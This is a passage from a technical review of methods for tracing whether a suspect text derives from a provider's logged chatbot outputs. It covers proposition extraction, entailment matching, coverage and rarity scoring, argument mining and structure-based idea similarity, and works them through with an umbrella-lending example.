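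Adding context to propositions creates duplicates. In the pipeline of *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), some facts became highly redundant after their context was restored, so a model selected the most specific facts that didn't repeat each other. Duplicates matter more in a provenance search than in fact-checking, because any score computed as a share of propositions counts a repeated idea twice.

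Finally, a model compares each proposition with the original text and discards those the text doesn't support. This check may miss plausible additions, which are the errors that matter here. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two model judges on a related task, checking prose that other models had written from database entries. In a hand-checked sample, one judge caught all ten contradictions and garbled names, and the other caught eight. But the judges flagged only one of twelve plausible additions that the data didn't support. An extractor that reads the umbrella column and adds "from a library" would be making this kind of error. To reduce the risk, the provider should extract propositions from the suspect passage without showing the model any candidate source.

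### Searching by proposition

Chen and colleagues tested whether a search works better when its index contains propositions instead of passages. They had GPT-4 split about 42,000 Wikipedia passages into propositions, then trained a much smaller model, Flan-T5-large, to do the same. This "Propositionizer" processed six million pages, which gave them three indexes of the same text:

| Unit | Number | Average length |
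| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | 41 million | 58.5 words |
| Sentences | 114 million | 21.0 words |
| Propositions | 257 million | 11.2 words |

An expert read the propositions that the small model had extracted from 50 passages. Of the 445 propositions, 1.3% lacked full support in their passage, 2.0% needed further splitting, and 3.1% didn't make sense on their own. The expert did not measure how many claims the model had left out.

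The team then searched each index with questions from five datasets. Each passage received the score of its best-matching unit, and a search succeeded if the answer appeared in one of the top five passages. Of the four embedding models they used, only DPR and GTR were trained on questions paired with passages that answer them (supervised training). The table gives the average success rates.

| Embedding model | Supervised | Passages | Sentences | Propositions |
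| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCSE | No | 34.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Contriever | No | 43.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| DPR | Yes | 57.3% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| GTR | Yes | 65.2% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

Propositions did better than passages on average with every model, by 12.0 and 9.7 points for the unsupervised models but only 2.6 and 2.8 for the supervised ones. On three datasets DPR had seen in training, propositions did slightly worse than passages, for example 70.7% against 71.6% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suggest that the supervised models had adapted to whole passages. On EntityQuestions, which DPR had not seen, propositions raised its success rate from 47.5% to 59.4%.

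The advantage was largest for questions about people and things that Wikipedia seldom mentions. This is encouraging for a provenance search, because the details worth finding are usually rare. However, a short factual question can typically be answered from a single proposition, and the search did badly on questions that couldn't. One question asked for the main character's name in the film *Layer Cake*. A passage in the index says who plays the lead and that his character has no name, but no single proposition contains both the question's subject and its answer.

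A later test gave the opposite result. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of dividing documents on six standard search collections, using four embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the propositions. Each search was scored from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it placed the relevant documents. With every model, propositions had the lowest average score of the six methods, 18–22% below ordinary paragraphs. The gap was especially large on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, at 23–49%.

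Zhou and colleagues attribute this to missing context, and a second experiment supports their explanation. They had the embedding model read a whole document first, then averaged the token vectors belonging to each proposition, so that each proposition's vector also reflected the surrounding text. Propositions then scored within 3–9% of paragraphs on average, and on ArguAna they did better than paragraphs with two of the four models. But the change made it harder to find a particular passage within a book, probably because propositions from the same book now had similar vectors. For the umbrella answer, added context would bring the library, the bus stops and the advertising back into the proposition vectors, though the column mentions none of them.

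The two studies also used different kinds of query. Each of Chen and colleagues' questions was about one fact, while a query in ArguAna is a whole argument, and Zhou and colleagues split only the documents. A single small claim is a poor match for a long query that contains several. A provenance search would split both the query and the documents, which neither study did. *GRASP* tested short questions again and found that propositions ranked better than sentences by 3.6 to 8.4 points out of 100, and better than the best index of subject–relation–object triples by 4.6 to 10.0. Its pool of text was small, though, and came only from passages that answered one of the questions. Together, these results suggest using propositions to look for individual claims, in addition to a passage search.

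### What extractors invent and leave out

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They measured how many extracted claims didn't follow from the text and how many of each sentence's verifiable details the claims missed.

| Extractor | Claims checked | Claims that don't follow from the text | Verifiable details omitted |
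| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 0.8% | 43.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 10.9% | 7.8% |

The most cautious extractor invented almost nothing but omitted nearly half of the details, and the most thorough one invented the most. The number of claims varied almost fourfold for the same answers and the same model. A provider therefore has to use the same extractor, with the same instructions, on the suspect passage and on the log. If it changes the instructions, the old and new lists are not comparable unless it processes the log again.

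In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested five extractors on reviews of computer-science papers, and these also missed claims more often than they invented them. The three open-weight extractors found 54–76% of the claims on a reference list, and 87–89% of what they extracted was on the list. OpenAI's o4-mini found 82% and GPT-5-mini 85%, both with 99% precision. A model also wrote the reference list, and the paper names it as o4-mini in one place and GPT-5-mini in another, so one of these two results is probably too favourable. Qwen3-4B, the extractor the team chose to use, scored only 0.45 out of 1 for extracting one claim at a time and 0.52 for extracting claims that make sense alone. These scores are far worse than the Propositionizer's 2–3% error rates. Reviews are harder to split than encyclopaedia articles, but the gap also shows how much the scores depend on the judge's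 standards.

Facts are harder to extract from lists and tables than from running prose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted 312.7 million facts from Wikipedia to make training data for language models. A simple extractor that treated everything as running prose found 48.7% of the facts in lists and tables. Separate instructions for prose, lists, tables and numbers raised this to 82.4%. Across all kinds of text, their system found 87.6% of the facts, and 94.1% of what it extracted was correct. Chatbots often answer in bullet points, so a provider would need to take similar care when extracting propositions from its log.

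Stronger models than these would probably omit and invent less, but using one does not settle how finely to split a text. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) examined 50 sets of claims that a small model had extracted from medical answers. The model had split one fact into several redundant claims in 12 sets, left several facts joined in 8, and invented a claim in 3. One invented claim was that doctors prefer ACE inhibitors to another class of drug for diabetic patients, when the answer had only mentioned ACE inhibitors. *MedRAGChecker* treats over-splitting as harmless because a checker can still verify each part, but in a provenance search it changes the score. If an extractor split the umbrella answer's one claim about advertising into three (the canopies could carry advertising, advertisers would pay, the money would cover the scheme), a single forgotten point would count as three.

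A list of extracted statements can be incomplete even when almost every statement in it is correct. *ReqGenX* (2026) used language models to split the requirements documents of older software into single statements. For most combinations of document set and model, fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support in the text, but the paper warns that splitting can still lose information. In the umbrella answer, the link between return rates and trust is the most important claim to extract. An extractor that finds three of the four claims has a recall of 75% whether it misses that link or the claim about advertising.

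### Deciding whether two propositions match

The comparison that takes the least computation is to embed each proposition and find the nearest vector from the other text. This works for rewordings and can run over a large index, but nearness mostly reflects shared subject matter, so "advertising would pay for the umbrellas" and "advertising would put people off the umbrellas" may have very similar vectors. Embeddings also compare numbers poorly. For this reason, *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a prototype that links claims in AI output to stored records, checks the value, unit and scale of numerical claims separately.

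An entailment test is stricter because it checks whether the second statement must be true if the first is. Models trained for this task, called natural language inference, label a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "the council lent 500 umbrellas in May" entails "the council lent umbrellas", but not the other way round. Two statements that entail each other make the same claim. People often generalise when they retell a text, so it is usually more useful to test whether the logged output entails the suspect passage than the reverse.

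The third option is to ask a language model whether the two propositions match. *PaperTrail* (2026), which matches claims in chatbot answers to claims in research papers, instructs the model to accept differences in wording, specificity or elaboration if the core assertion is the same, and to reject claims that only share a topic. This standard is looser than mutual entailment, as it probably has to be for matching retellings.

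Metropolitansky and Larson compared the last two methods while checking whether extracted claims followed from their source. They labelled 80 claims by hand. An inference model from 2020 labelled 32 of these differently in one set-up and 12 in another, while GPT-4o with a written prompt labelled 5 differently. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on a task closer to provenance search, deciding whether two claims express the same proposition. Its answers matched a human's on 134 of 150 pairs (89.3%). Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for an extractor whose claims were often long or lacked enough context, so poor extraction also makes matching less reliable.

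Small error rates add up in a search. Suppose a suspect passage has two propositions and the provider compares them with four from each of 100 shortlisted outputs, for a total of 800 pairs. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about eight false matches. The provider can reduce the number of judgments by using vectors to pick the nearest proposition in each output and having the judge check only that one.

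Published systems already combine these steps, though for other purposes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) split reworded medical notes into facts and used a language model to test whether the original notes entailed each fact. The source of each reworded note was already known. *ProvenanceTrace* had to find the supporting record, and its first five results included one 91.3% of the time for a set of financial AI agents and 72.7% of the time for questions about Wikipedia. Saxena and colleagues did not compare this with a passage search. Their system also finds candidates mainly through names and keywords, and the umbrella column has no names. A record can support a claim without being its source, so these figures do not measure how often the system finds the actual source.

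### Scoring in both directions

Once the judge has decided which propositions match, the provider can calculate two scores for a pair of texts:

passage coverage = propositions in the suspect passage that match the output / all propositions in the suspect passage

output coverage = propositions in the output that match the suspect passage / all propositions in the output

Chen and colleagues used a graded version of this to compare their extractor's lists with GPT-4's. Instead of deciding whether each proposition matches, they took its highest similarity to any proposition on the other list and averaged these values. In symbols, for a suspect passage with propositions s₁ to s_m and an output with propositions l₁ to l_n:

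passage coverage = (1/m) × Σᵢ max over j of sim(sᵢ, lⱼ)

Output coverage swaps the two lists. The graded version avoids a cut-off, but many weak similarities can add up to a fairly high score even when no propositions really match.

A reasonable extractor would split the umbrella answer into four propositions and the newspaper column into two:

| Logged output | Newspaper column |
| --- | --- |
| A library could lend umbrellas from boxes at bus stops. | No match |
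| Advertising on the umbrellas' canopies would pay for the lending scheme. | No match |
| The council could compare the return rates of the lent umbrellas by district. | Someone could hand out free umbrellas in a town and count which ones come back. |
| The return rates of the umbrellas would show where people have stopped trusting public services. | The count of returned umbrellas would show where people have given up on their council. |

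Both of the column's propositions match propositions in the output, so passage coverage is 100%. Two of the output's four propositions match propositions in the column, so output coverage is 50%. By comparison, the F1 overlap of the words in the two texts was only about 0.21.

This result depends on a lenient judge. The output does not state that the umbrellas are free, and losing trust in public services is not quite the same as giving up on a council. A strict entailment test could reject both pairs, giving a score of zero. The result also depends on the extractor. If it failed to split the column's sentence, no single claim in the output would entail that sentence. If it listed "the umbrellas would be free" separately, passage coverage would fall to 2 of 3. *TriQua* proposes a scoring method for fact-checking in which a claim with a wrong modifier loses only part of its score. In a provenance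 search, "free" would then lower the match score only a little.

A single average of the two scores doesn't show which one is low. With a passage coverage of 100% and an output coverage of 50%, the harmonic mean, the same F1 formula as before, is 0.67. A column that repeated both claims of a two-claim output and added two of its own would also score 0.67, with a passage coverage of 50% and an output coverage of 100%. The whole passage could come from the output in the first case, but only half of it could in the second.

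The average is more misleading when the texts differ greatly in length. Suppose a writer puts all four claims of the umbrella answer into an article with 40 propositions. Passage coverage is 10%, output coverage is 100%, and the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two unrelated answers about libraries that each have 11 propositions and share two platitudes also score 0.18. Output coverage distinguishes the two cases because it is 100% for the article and 18% for the unrelated answers.

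The provider should therefore look at both scores and the counts behind them. A passage that makes only one claim can easily match something in a large log, which gives a coverage of 1 out of 1, or 100%.

### Giving rare propositions more weight

Coverage treats all matches alike, although finding the claim about trust in the column is much stronger evidence than finding a claim that libraries lend things. BM25 deals with the same problem by giving rare words more weight, and a provider can do this with propositions:

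weight(p) = log₁₀(N / n(p))

Here N is the number of logged outputs and n(p) is the number that contain a proposition matching p. A claim that appears in every output has a weight of 0, and each tenfold increase in rarity adds 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log has a billion outputs. The proposition that a library should lend umbrellas appears in 100,000 of them, so it has a weight of 4. Paying for a public scheme with advertising appears in a million (weight 3), counting returned umbrellas by district appears in 1,000 (weight 6), and using the returns to measure trust appears in ten (weight 8). The column matches the last two propositions, so its weighted output coverage is 14/21, or 67%, instead of the unweighted 50%.

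Everything in the column has a match, so its passage coverage is 100% whatever the weights are. A passage of two platitudes would also score 100%. The passages differ in the total weight of their matches, which is 14 for the column but only 2 for the platitudes if each appears in 100 million outputs.

Adding the weights treats the propositions as independent, but an output that counts returned umbrellas by district is more likely than others to include the purpose of the count, so the total of 14 overstates the evidence. The counts also depend on the judge. A lenient judge finds more matches for every claim, which makes every claim look more common.

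### Negation, hedging, irony and generality

A columnist might write, "Counting umbrellas would never tell a council whom it has lost." This contradicts the logged output, so an entailment test would find no support and a fact-checker would report a conflict. But the columnist may well have read the umbrella answer and disagreed with it. A contradiction about an unusual idea is evidence of a connection to the output, and a provider should record it separately from unrelated claims. To detect the contradiction, the extractor has to preserve the "never". Wang and colleagues' system stores negations and conditions as part of the claim, whereas a bare triple such as (umbrella returns, show, distrust) could easily lose them.

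Hedges call for a similar choice. The statement "umbrella returns might show distrust" does not imply that they do, so a strict test rejects a retelling that drops the "might". But Ghafouri and Ferrara found that hedges are among the first things to disappear when AI agents pass on a news article. People may drop them too. It is probably best to extract the hedge, so that the list remains faithful to the text, but ignore it when matching.

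Irony can be harder to match. *VeriFact* instructs the model to take the text at face value. Given "Marvellous, now we can all post back our free brollies to show how much we love the council", a literal extractor would produce the claim that returning free umbrellas shows support for the council. This would miss the writer's opinion but keep the idea, which the search needs. "Nothing says trust like a missing umbrella" is harder still, because its literal meaning is the reverse of the output's claim. A provider that records contradictions could still find it, since it would count as a contradiction about the same unusual subject.

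A general claim follows from its instance but not vice versa, as with the family's illnesses in the mother's story. A column that said only that some lending scheme can reveal distrust would therefore match the umbrella answer, but its weight would be low, because answers about library books and hire bikes would match it equally well. The same applies to small losses of detail. Wang and colleagues noticed that language models often replaced exact dates with years when rewriting articles. "In March 1932" entails "in 1932", so the change passes a test of whether the output entails the passage but fails the reverse test.

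Finally, a passage may list well-known facts, for example that libraries lend things, councils are short of money and people lose umbrellas. A long answer about libraries might contain all of them, so the passage would have 100% coverage whether or not its writer ever saw the answer. Rarity weights help only when the list is short, because fourteen such facts with a weight of 1 each have the same total as the umbrella column's two matches. A provider could ignore propositions below a minimum weight, but it would then miss a writer who had borrowed an unusual selection of common ideas.

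## Comparing arguments and the structure of ideas

A list of propositions leaves out how the propositions relate to one another. Two invented sentences show why that matters:

> Lending umbrellas would show a council where it has lost trust, but half of them would disappear.

> Half of the umbrellas would disappear, but lending them would show a council where it has lost trust.

An extractor would produce the same two propositions from both sentences, so coverage is 100% in each direction, even though the first is an argument against the scheme and the second is an argument for it.

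Two texts can also share an idea but few claims. A proposal to lend bicycles at railway stations and see which neighbourhoods return them contains the same idea as the logged umbrella answer. But a judge that compares single claims may reject every pair, because one text is about bicycles and the other is about umbrellas.

Researchers have tried to represent the missing relations by treating a text either as an argument or as a solution to a problem.

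### Premises and conclusions

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises that someone gives as reasons for it. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) uses a strict logical version of this definition, in which the premises must not contradict each other, the conclusion must follow from them, and no premise may be superfluous.

The umbrella answer contains such an argument only if the reader supplies a step that the text leaves out:

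- Premise: a library could lend umbrellas, which borrowers could easily keep.
- Premise: the council could compare return rates by district.
- Unstated premise: people who have stopped trusting public services are less likely to return a borrowed umbrella.
- Conclusion: the return rates would show where people have stopped trusting public services.

The sentence about advertising supports a different conclusion, that the town could afford the scheme. The newspaper column about brollies repeats the argument about trust, including the gap in its reasoning, and leaves out the argument about money.

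Heldring and Torres compare two arguments with a weighted sum:

similarity = σ × (shared premises / all distinct premises) + (1 − σ) × (shared consequences / all distinct consequences)

Two premises count as shared if each entails the other. The second fraction compares what the two conclusions imply. σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the premises. The similarity is 1 only if the arguments have equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions, whatever their wording.

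This is too strict for most retellings. Under these rules, "the earth is round" has only one consequence, itself. "The earth is round and blue" has four: it is round, it is blue, it is round or blue, and it is round and blue. The two conclusions share one of the four, so their similarity is 0.25. Adding a third claim raises the number of consequences to 18 and lowers the similarity to 1/18. So if a columnist concluded that umbrella returns would reveal distrust, cost less than a survey and amuse the voters, sharing the first point with the logged answer would add almost nothing to the similarity score.

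A provider would also do better to keep the two fractions separate, because a critic can borrow someone's premises and reject the conclusion. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) gives an example of two arguments with a premise similarity of 0.913 and a conclusion similarity of 0.653. Heldring and Torres's formula would combine these into 0.78 with equal weights, or about 0.71 if the premises counted for only a fifth. Neither total shows that the premises are more alike than the conclusions.

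Heldring and Torres tested their method on 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies. They computed the similarity of every pair, condensed the results into 100 numbers per argument and trained five kinds of classifier on them. The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.842 to 0.884, compared with 0.780 to 0.872 using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The test measured how well the method sorts arguments into categories, not how well it finds a matching argument in a collection. The method also required about 646,000 pairwise comparisons, which rules out using the same procedure on a log of billions of outputs.

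### Which side a text is on

Passage embeddings mostly don't capture which side a text takes. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used embedding models to search for arguments on one side of a given claim, either for or against. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best model they tried, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but argued the wrong side. Adding a reranking model that processed the claim and the argument together only reduced this to 38.5%.

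Further training cut the share to 2%, but the model then returned more arguments on the wrong topic. On one test set, their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. To find out why, Sparacino and colleagues removed words from the query one at a time and measured how the similarity changed. The trained model gave more weight to words such as "supporting" and less to the subject of the claim.

Embeddings don't capture which side a text takes, which is often useful in a provenance search. A first-stage search that required agreement would miss the source of a column that attacked the umbrella answer.

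### Extracting arguments from ordinary text

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of premises, conclusions and the relations between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in steps. A language model lists the statements that contribute to the argument, merges those that belong together and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. It then picks the main conclusion and looks for the statements that support or attack it. It repeats the search for each statement it finds, until every statement has a place in a graph.

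Later steps add detail that a list of propositions can't represent. The system distinguishes premises that each support the conclusion separately from premises that work only together, like those of the umbrella argument. It also distinguishes two kinds of attack. If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, one reply is that the lawn isn't wet. Another is that the sprinkler was on overnight, which is called an undercut because it accepts the premise but denies that it shows rain. A reader of the umbrella column might reply that people keep umbrellas in the districts where it rains most. That reply makes neither of the column's claims, but it makes sense only as an answer to the inference from umbrellas to trust. A search could therefore match the reply to the column if the graph contains that inference.

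The system can also add unstated premises. This would help when someone retelling a source spells out what it only implied. But Pirozelli and colleagues note that adding them can produce trivial statements, and in a provenance search these would match many unrelated texts.

They tested the system on 42 short textbook arguments averaging 332 characters. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. Where the system and the textbook had at least two statements in common, 80.6% of the links between statements were right. It could not handle unstated conclusions, so it would fail on the two umbrella sentences that open this section, where only the order of the clauses shows what the writer thinks the council should do.

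Longer texts were much harder. On persuasive essays by students, the system scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, while a specially trained system from 2022 scored 55.7. Part of the reason is that the test required each statement to start and end exactly where human annotators had marked. But even when the researchers supplied the annotators' statements, the score rose only to 22.9. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably from run to run, so if a provider extracted graphs from the same text twice, the two might not fully match.

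For now, argument mining seems most useful for comparing a shortlist more closely. It finds conclusions more reliably than any other part of an argument, and a provider could compare conclusions separately without relying on the whole graph.

### Purpose, mechanism and implementation

Many logged outputs propose something instead of arguing for it. Engineers and designers often describe a proposal on three levels: its purpose is what it should achieve, its mechanism is the principle by which it works, and its implementation is the concrete objects and procedures. A proposal can have several parts, each with its own three levels. The umbrella answer has two:

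| Level | Testing trust | Paying for the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find out where people have stopped trusting public services | Cover the costs |
| Mechanism | People who distrust a lender are less likely to return what they borrow | Advertisers pay to be seen in public |
| Implementation | Umbrellas, boxes at bus stops, return rates by district | Advertising on the canopies |

The newspaper column keeps the purpose and mechanism of the first part, along with the umbrellas and the counting. The writer who lends bicycles keeps both the purpose and mechanism but changes most of the implementation. A third writer might propose umbrellas at bus stops, with advertising on the canopies, only to keep passengers dry. That text would share most of the objects with the logged answer but not the unusual idea.

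Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) turned this scheme into a similarity measure in *StructSim*. They developed it to judge how varied a set of ideas is, such as those a chatbot suggests, not to trace sources.

A language model first reads each idea once, together with the problem it is meant to solve, and lists the purposes, mechanisms and implementations. It marks the central purpose and the central mechanism as core and the rest as supporting. It writes each mechanism in a concrete form and in a general form, which replaces the particular objects with general words. For the umbrellas, the general form might be "users who distrust an owner keep the borrowed object". The model is also instructed to paraphrase the idea and check whether it would extract the same items from the paraphrase.

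The system then embeds the items and groups similar ones into concepts, separately for each level. It sets the cut-off for grouping at the distance that separates the closest 5% of pairs from the rest. Each concept's vector is the average of its members' vectors.

An item can lie between concepts, so it belongs partly to each of the three nearest. Its weight for concept c is

w(x, c) = exp(cos(x, c) / 0.05) / Σ exp(cos(x, c′) / 0.05), summed over the three nearest concepts c′

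If the three similarities are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two items with different wording count as similar if they have similar weights for the same concepts.

The weights always add up to 1, even if all three concepts are far away. A provider that kept a fixed set of concepts and added new outputs to it would therefore describe a new idea as a mixture of old ones. The test of trust, for example, might be described as part "lending schemes" and part "residents' surveys". This was less of a risk in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because they formed the concepts using all the ideas they compared.

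### How StructSim calculates the score

To compare two ideas on one level, StructSim finds the best match in the second idea for each item of the first and averages the similarity scores of these matches. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the mean of the two averages. The core purpose and core mechanism each have a weight of 1.25 in these averages, and every other item has a weight of 1. The result is close to the average of the two graded coverage scores for propositions, so it also doesn't show which text contains the extra material.

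The system separately compares the links between levels, such as the link between a mechanism and the purpose it serves. It divides the links that two ideas share by all the links that either contains, and gives rare links more weight. A link or concept that occurs in n ideas has a rarity weight of 1 / log₂(1 + n), which is 1 for a single idea and 0.25 for 15. The final score is

S = 0.2 × purpose + 0.4 × mechanism + 0.3 × implementation + 0.1 × links

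The three umbrella-like texts show what these weights do. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that items are either identical (1) or unrelated (0) and that all links are equally rare. The logged answer has a core and a supporting mechanism, and the column has only the core one. From the answer to the column the average is 1.25 / 2.25, or 0.56. In the other direction it is 1, so the mechanism score is 0.78. Similar calculations give the other values:

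| Text compared with the logged answer | Purpose | Mechanism | Implementation | Links | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper column about brollies | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Bicycles to test trust | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Umbrellas with advertising, to keep passengers dry | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The column scores clearly highest. But the bicycle plan, which reuses the unusual idea, scores hardly more than the plan with only the ordinary parts. Raising the core weight from 1.25 to 5 would separate them, with totals of 0.66 and 0.38. Yang and colleagues describe their settings as a choice of emphasis rather than the best for every use, and a provenance search would probably need different settings.

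A higher core weight helps only if the language model marks the right part as core. The user in the example asked for ideas for a town library, so the model might well label lending umbrellas as core and the test of trust as a useful extra. The columnist treated the test of trust as the main idea and the umbrellas as secondary.

### The test with engineers

Yang and colleagues used four design problems: an exercise device for travellers, a way to reduce accidents among people who text while walking, a measuring cup for blind people, and a device that helps a home save energy. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 ideas for each. For 60 of these, another model, Opus 4.8, wrote two variants that kept or changed the core mechanism, the implementation or the supporting parts. Twelve people with engineering experience, three per problem, read each original with its two variants and chose the more similar variant,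 or neither.

The majority chose one of the variants in 233 of the 240 triples, and StructSim agreed with that choice in 87.1% of them. Embedding the whole text with text-embedding-3-small reached 52.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best embedding baseline reached 56.2%. It combined the embedding of the whole text with that of a short description, written by GPT-5.5, of how the idea solves the problem.

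These averages include some very odd results. For some types of triple, the whole-text embedding was right in only 3% or 5% of cases. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so something must have led the embeddings to the wrong answer.

The instructions for writing the variants suggest what it was. They told Opus 4.8 to write "similar" variants with words and sentence structures very different from the original's, and "different" variants that echoed the original's wording. A variant's category depended on whether it kept the implementation or the supporting parts, not on whether it kept the core mechanism. The wording could therefore favour the right answer, the wrong answer or neither, depending on which variants formed the triple. The table sorts the results by which of these the wording favoured, for the 212 triples where the engineers' choice agreed with the intended answer.

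| Intended answer | Other variant | Wording favours | Triples | StructSim | Best embedding baseline | Whole-text embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mechanism, new supporting parts | New mechanism, same supporting parts | Right answer | 33 | 0.970 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Same mechanism, new implementation | New mechanism, same implementation | Right answer | 31 | 0.935 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
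| Same mechanism, new implementation | Both new | Neither | 36 | 0.917 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Both new | Wrong answer | 40 | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Same mechanism and supporting parts | Same mechanism, new supporting parts | Wrong answer | 37 | 0.811 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Same mechanism, new implementation | Wrong answer | 35 | 0.686 | 0.143 | 0.029 |

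Yang and colleagues were surprised that embeddings scored only 0.600 when one variant kept everything and the other kept nothing, which should be the easiest comparison. The wording explains this result too, because the variant that kept everything used new words and the other reused the old ones. Where the wording favoured neither variant, embeddings scored slightly higher than StructSim (0.972 against 0.917, a difference of two triples).

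The full gap between 0.871 and 0.562 is therefore weak evidence of how StructSim would compare with embeddings on ordinary text. The first two rows are better evidence for the method. StructSim was correct on 61 of those 64 triples and the embeddings on 51, even though the wording helped the embeddings. StructSim seems to detect a shared mechanism even when a competing text shares the surrounding details.

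This test still differs from a provenance search in several ways. Each set of concepts came from only 220 ideas, all about one problem, and the system had to choose between two candidates instead of finding one among billions. The two embedding baselines were text-embedding-3-small, which dates from 2024, and the older all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A machine wrote every text, in at most 50 words per variant, so the test included no cases of a person reading an idea and later retelling it from memory.

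### A second test, with stories

A test with newer embedding models and without the wording trap found a much smaller benefit from extraction. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems decided which of two stories was more like a third. The stories were Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. Human annotators judged similarity by theme, course of action and outcome, ignoring names and settings. The organisers kept only triples on which two language models had disagreed, so the cases were hard.

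The best system that gave each story a single vector first extracted a description of the course of action and embedded only that. It got 72.0% of the 400 test triples right. The runner-up used the same embedding model, gemini-embedding-001, and, according to Hatzel and colleagues, only adjusted the resulting vectors. It got 71.25% right, a difference of three triples. The best system that had a language model compare the stories directly reached 78.0%, about the accuracy the organisers estimate for a single annotator.

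Direct comparison also did well in another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which each method picked ideas that added something new to an existing set. On a scale from 1 to 5, engineers rated the novelty of StructSim's picks at 3.21 on average and that of the sets picked by GPT-5.5 at 2.86 to 2.94, but the differences were not statistically significant. Stored structures are therefore useful in a provenance search mainly because a provider can prepare them in advance and search them quickly. A language model that reads both texts may judge the shortlisted matches as well or better.

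### A separate vector for each part

A first-stage search needs something simpler than a graph. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 259,340 computer-science papers three vectors, one for the problem it addresses, one for its method and one for its findings. A search can then match papers by method even if they address different problems.

The three encoders were trained on pairs of papers in which one cited the other. The papers in each pair also had at least ten references in common or appeared together in the reference lists of at least ten other papers. A language model classified whether each pair was connected by problem, method or findings. The method encoder learned to place papers with related methods close together and to keep apart papers that shared a problem but used different methods. Each encoder received only the relevant part of a paper,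 which a language model had extracted.

In a test with 500 conference submissions, the combined search found 32.9% of the relevant earlier papers within its first 30 results. The best baseline, an embedding model for scientific papers called SPECTER2, found 28.2% from titles and abstracts. Each of the three vectors alone found about 30%, so most of the gain came from combining them. The combined search did not improve on word matching at the top of the list. BM25 placed at least one relevant paper in its first nine results for 71.0% of the queries, compared with 70.2% for the combined search.

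The advantage over SPECTER2 also disappeared in biomedicine, where Liu and colleagues used the encoders without retraining them. The two systems found 74.0% and 74.2% of the relevant biomedical papers in the first 30 results. Logged outputs cover every subject, and chatbot answers don't cite one another, so a provider would have to find its training pairs elsewhere. It could, for example, pay people to retell outputs and label which parts they kept.

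Liu and colleagues also subtracted the problem vector from the method vector to represent the step from problem to method. The aim is to find similar reasoning about different subjects, such as a hospital looking for unhappy wards by counting how many borrowed pens are returned. Searching with these difference vectors found 18.0% of the relevant papers in the first 30 results, compared with 16.0% for the best ordinary embedding. This small gain might help with adaptations like the bicycle plan if it carried over to other kinds of text.

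### Reranking by facet

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether a research idea is new. The system collects papers by keyword and by similar snippets, then keeps the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the idea. GPT-4o reranks these by facet: application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on every facet come first, followed by those that share the domain and purpose. The system uses facets only for this reranking. A language model then reads the top ten papers and decides whether the idea is new.

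Of 58 ideas that were not new, the full system recognised 89.7% as such. The figure fell to 13.8% with a reranker that judged only general relevance, and to 10.3% with embeddings alone. The difference between the two rerankers is large given that the top ten papers chosen by facet and by general relevance had eight in common on average. The other two papers may often have included the decisive one, but the final model's verdicts may also have been unstable.

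The experiment contained no new ideas, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test with both new and existing ideas, the final judge was right on 81% of 32 ideas. Shahid and colleagues point out that the same experts wrote the judge's examples and labelled the test ideas, which may have given the judge an advantage.

A provider could adopt the method but would need to rank answers by mechanism first, which would give the umbrella answer a better chance. A writer who adapts an idea deliberately changes its domain, and the umbrella column no longer mentions the library, so ranking by domain and purpose would favour other answers about libraries.

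### How general the description should be

All these methods depend on how generally the extractor describes an idea. The central point of the umbrella answer can take at least four forms:

1. The share of library umbrellas that come back to boxes at bus stops shows in which districts people have stopped trusting public services.
2. The number of free umbrellas that people return shows where they distrust the council.
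3. Whether people return a borrowed object shows whether they trust the lender.
4. People's behaviour reveals their attitudes.

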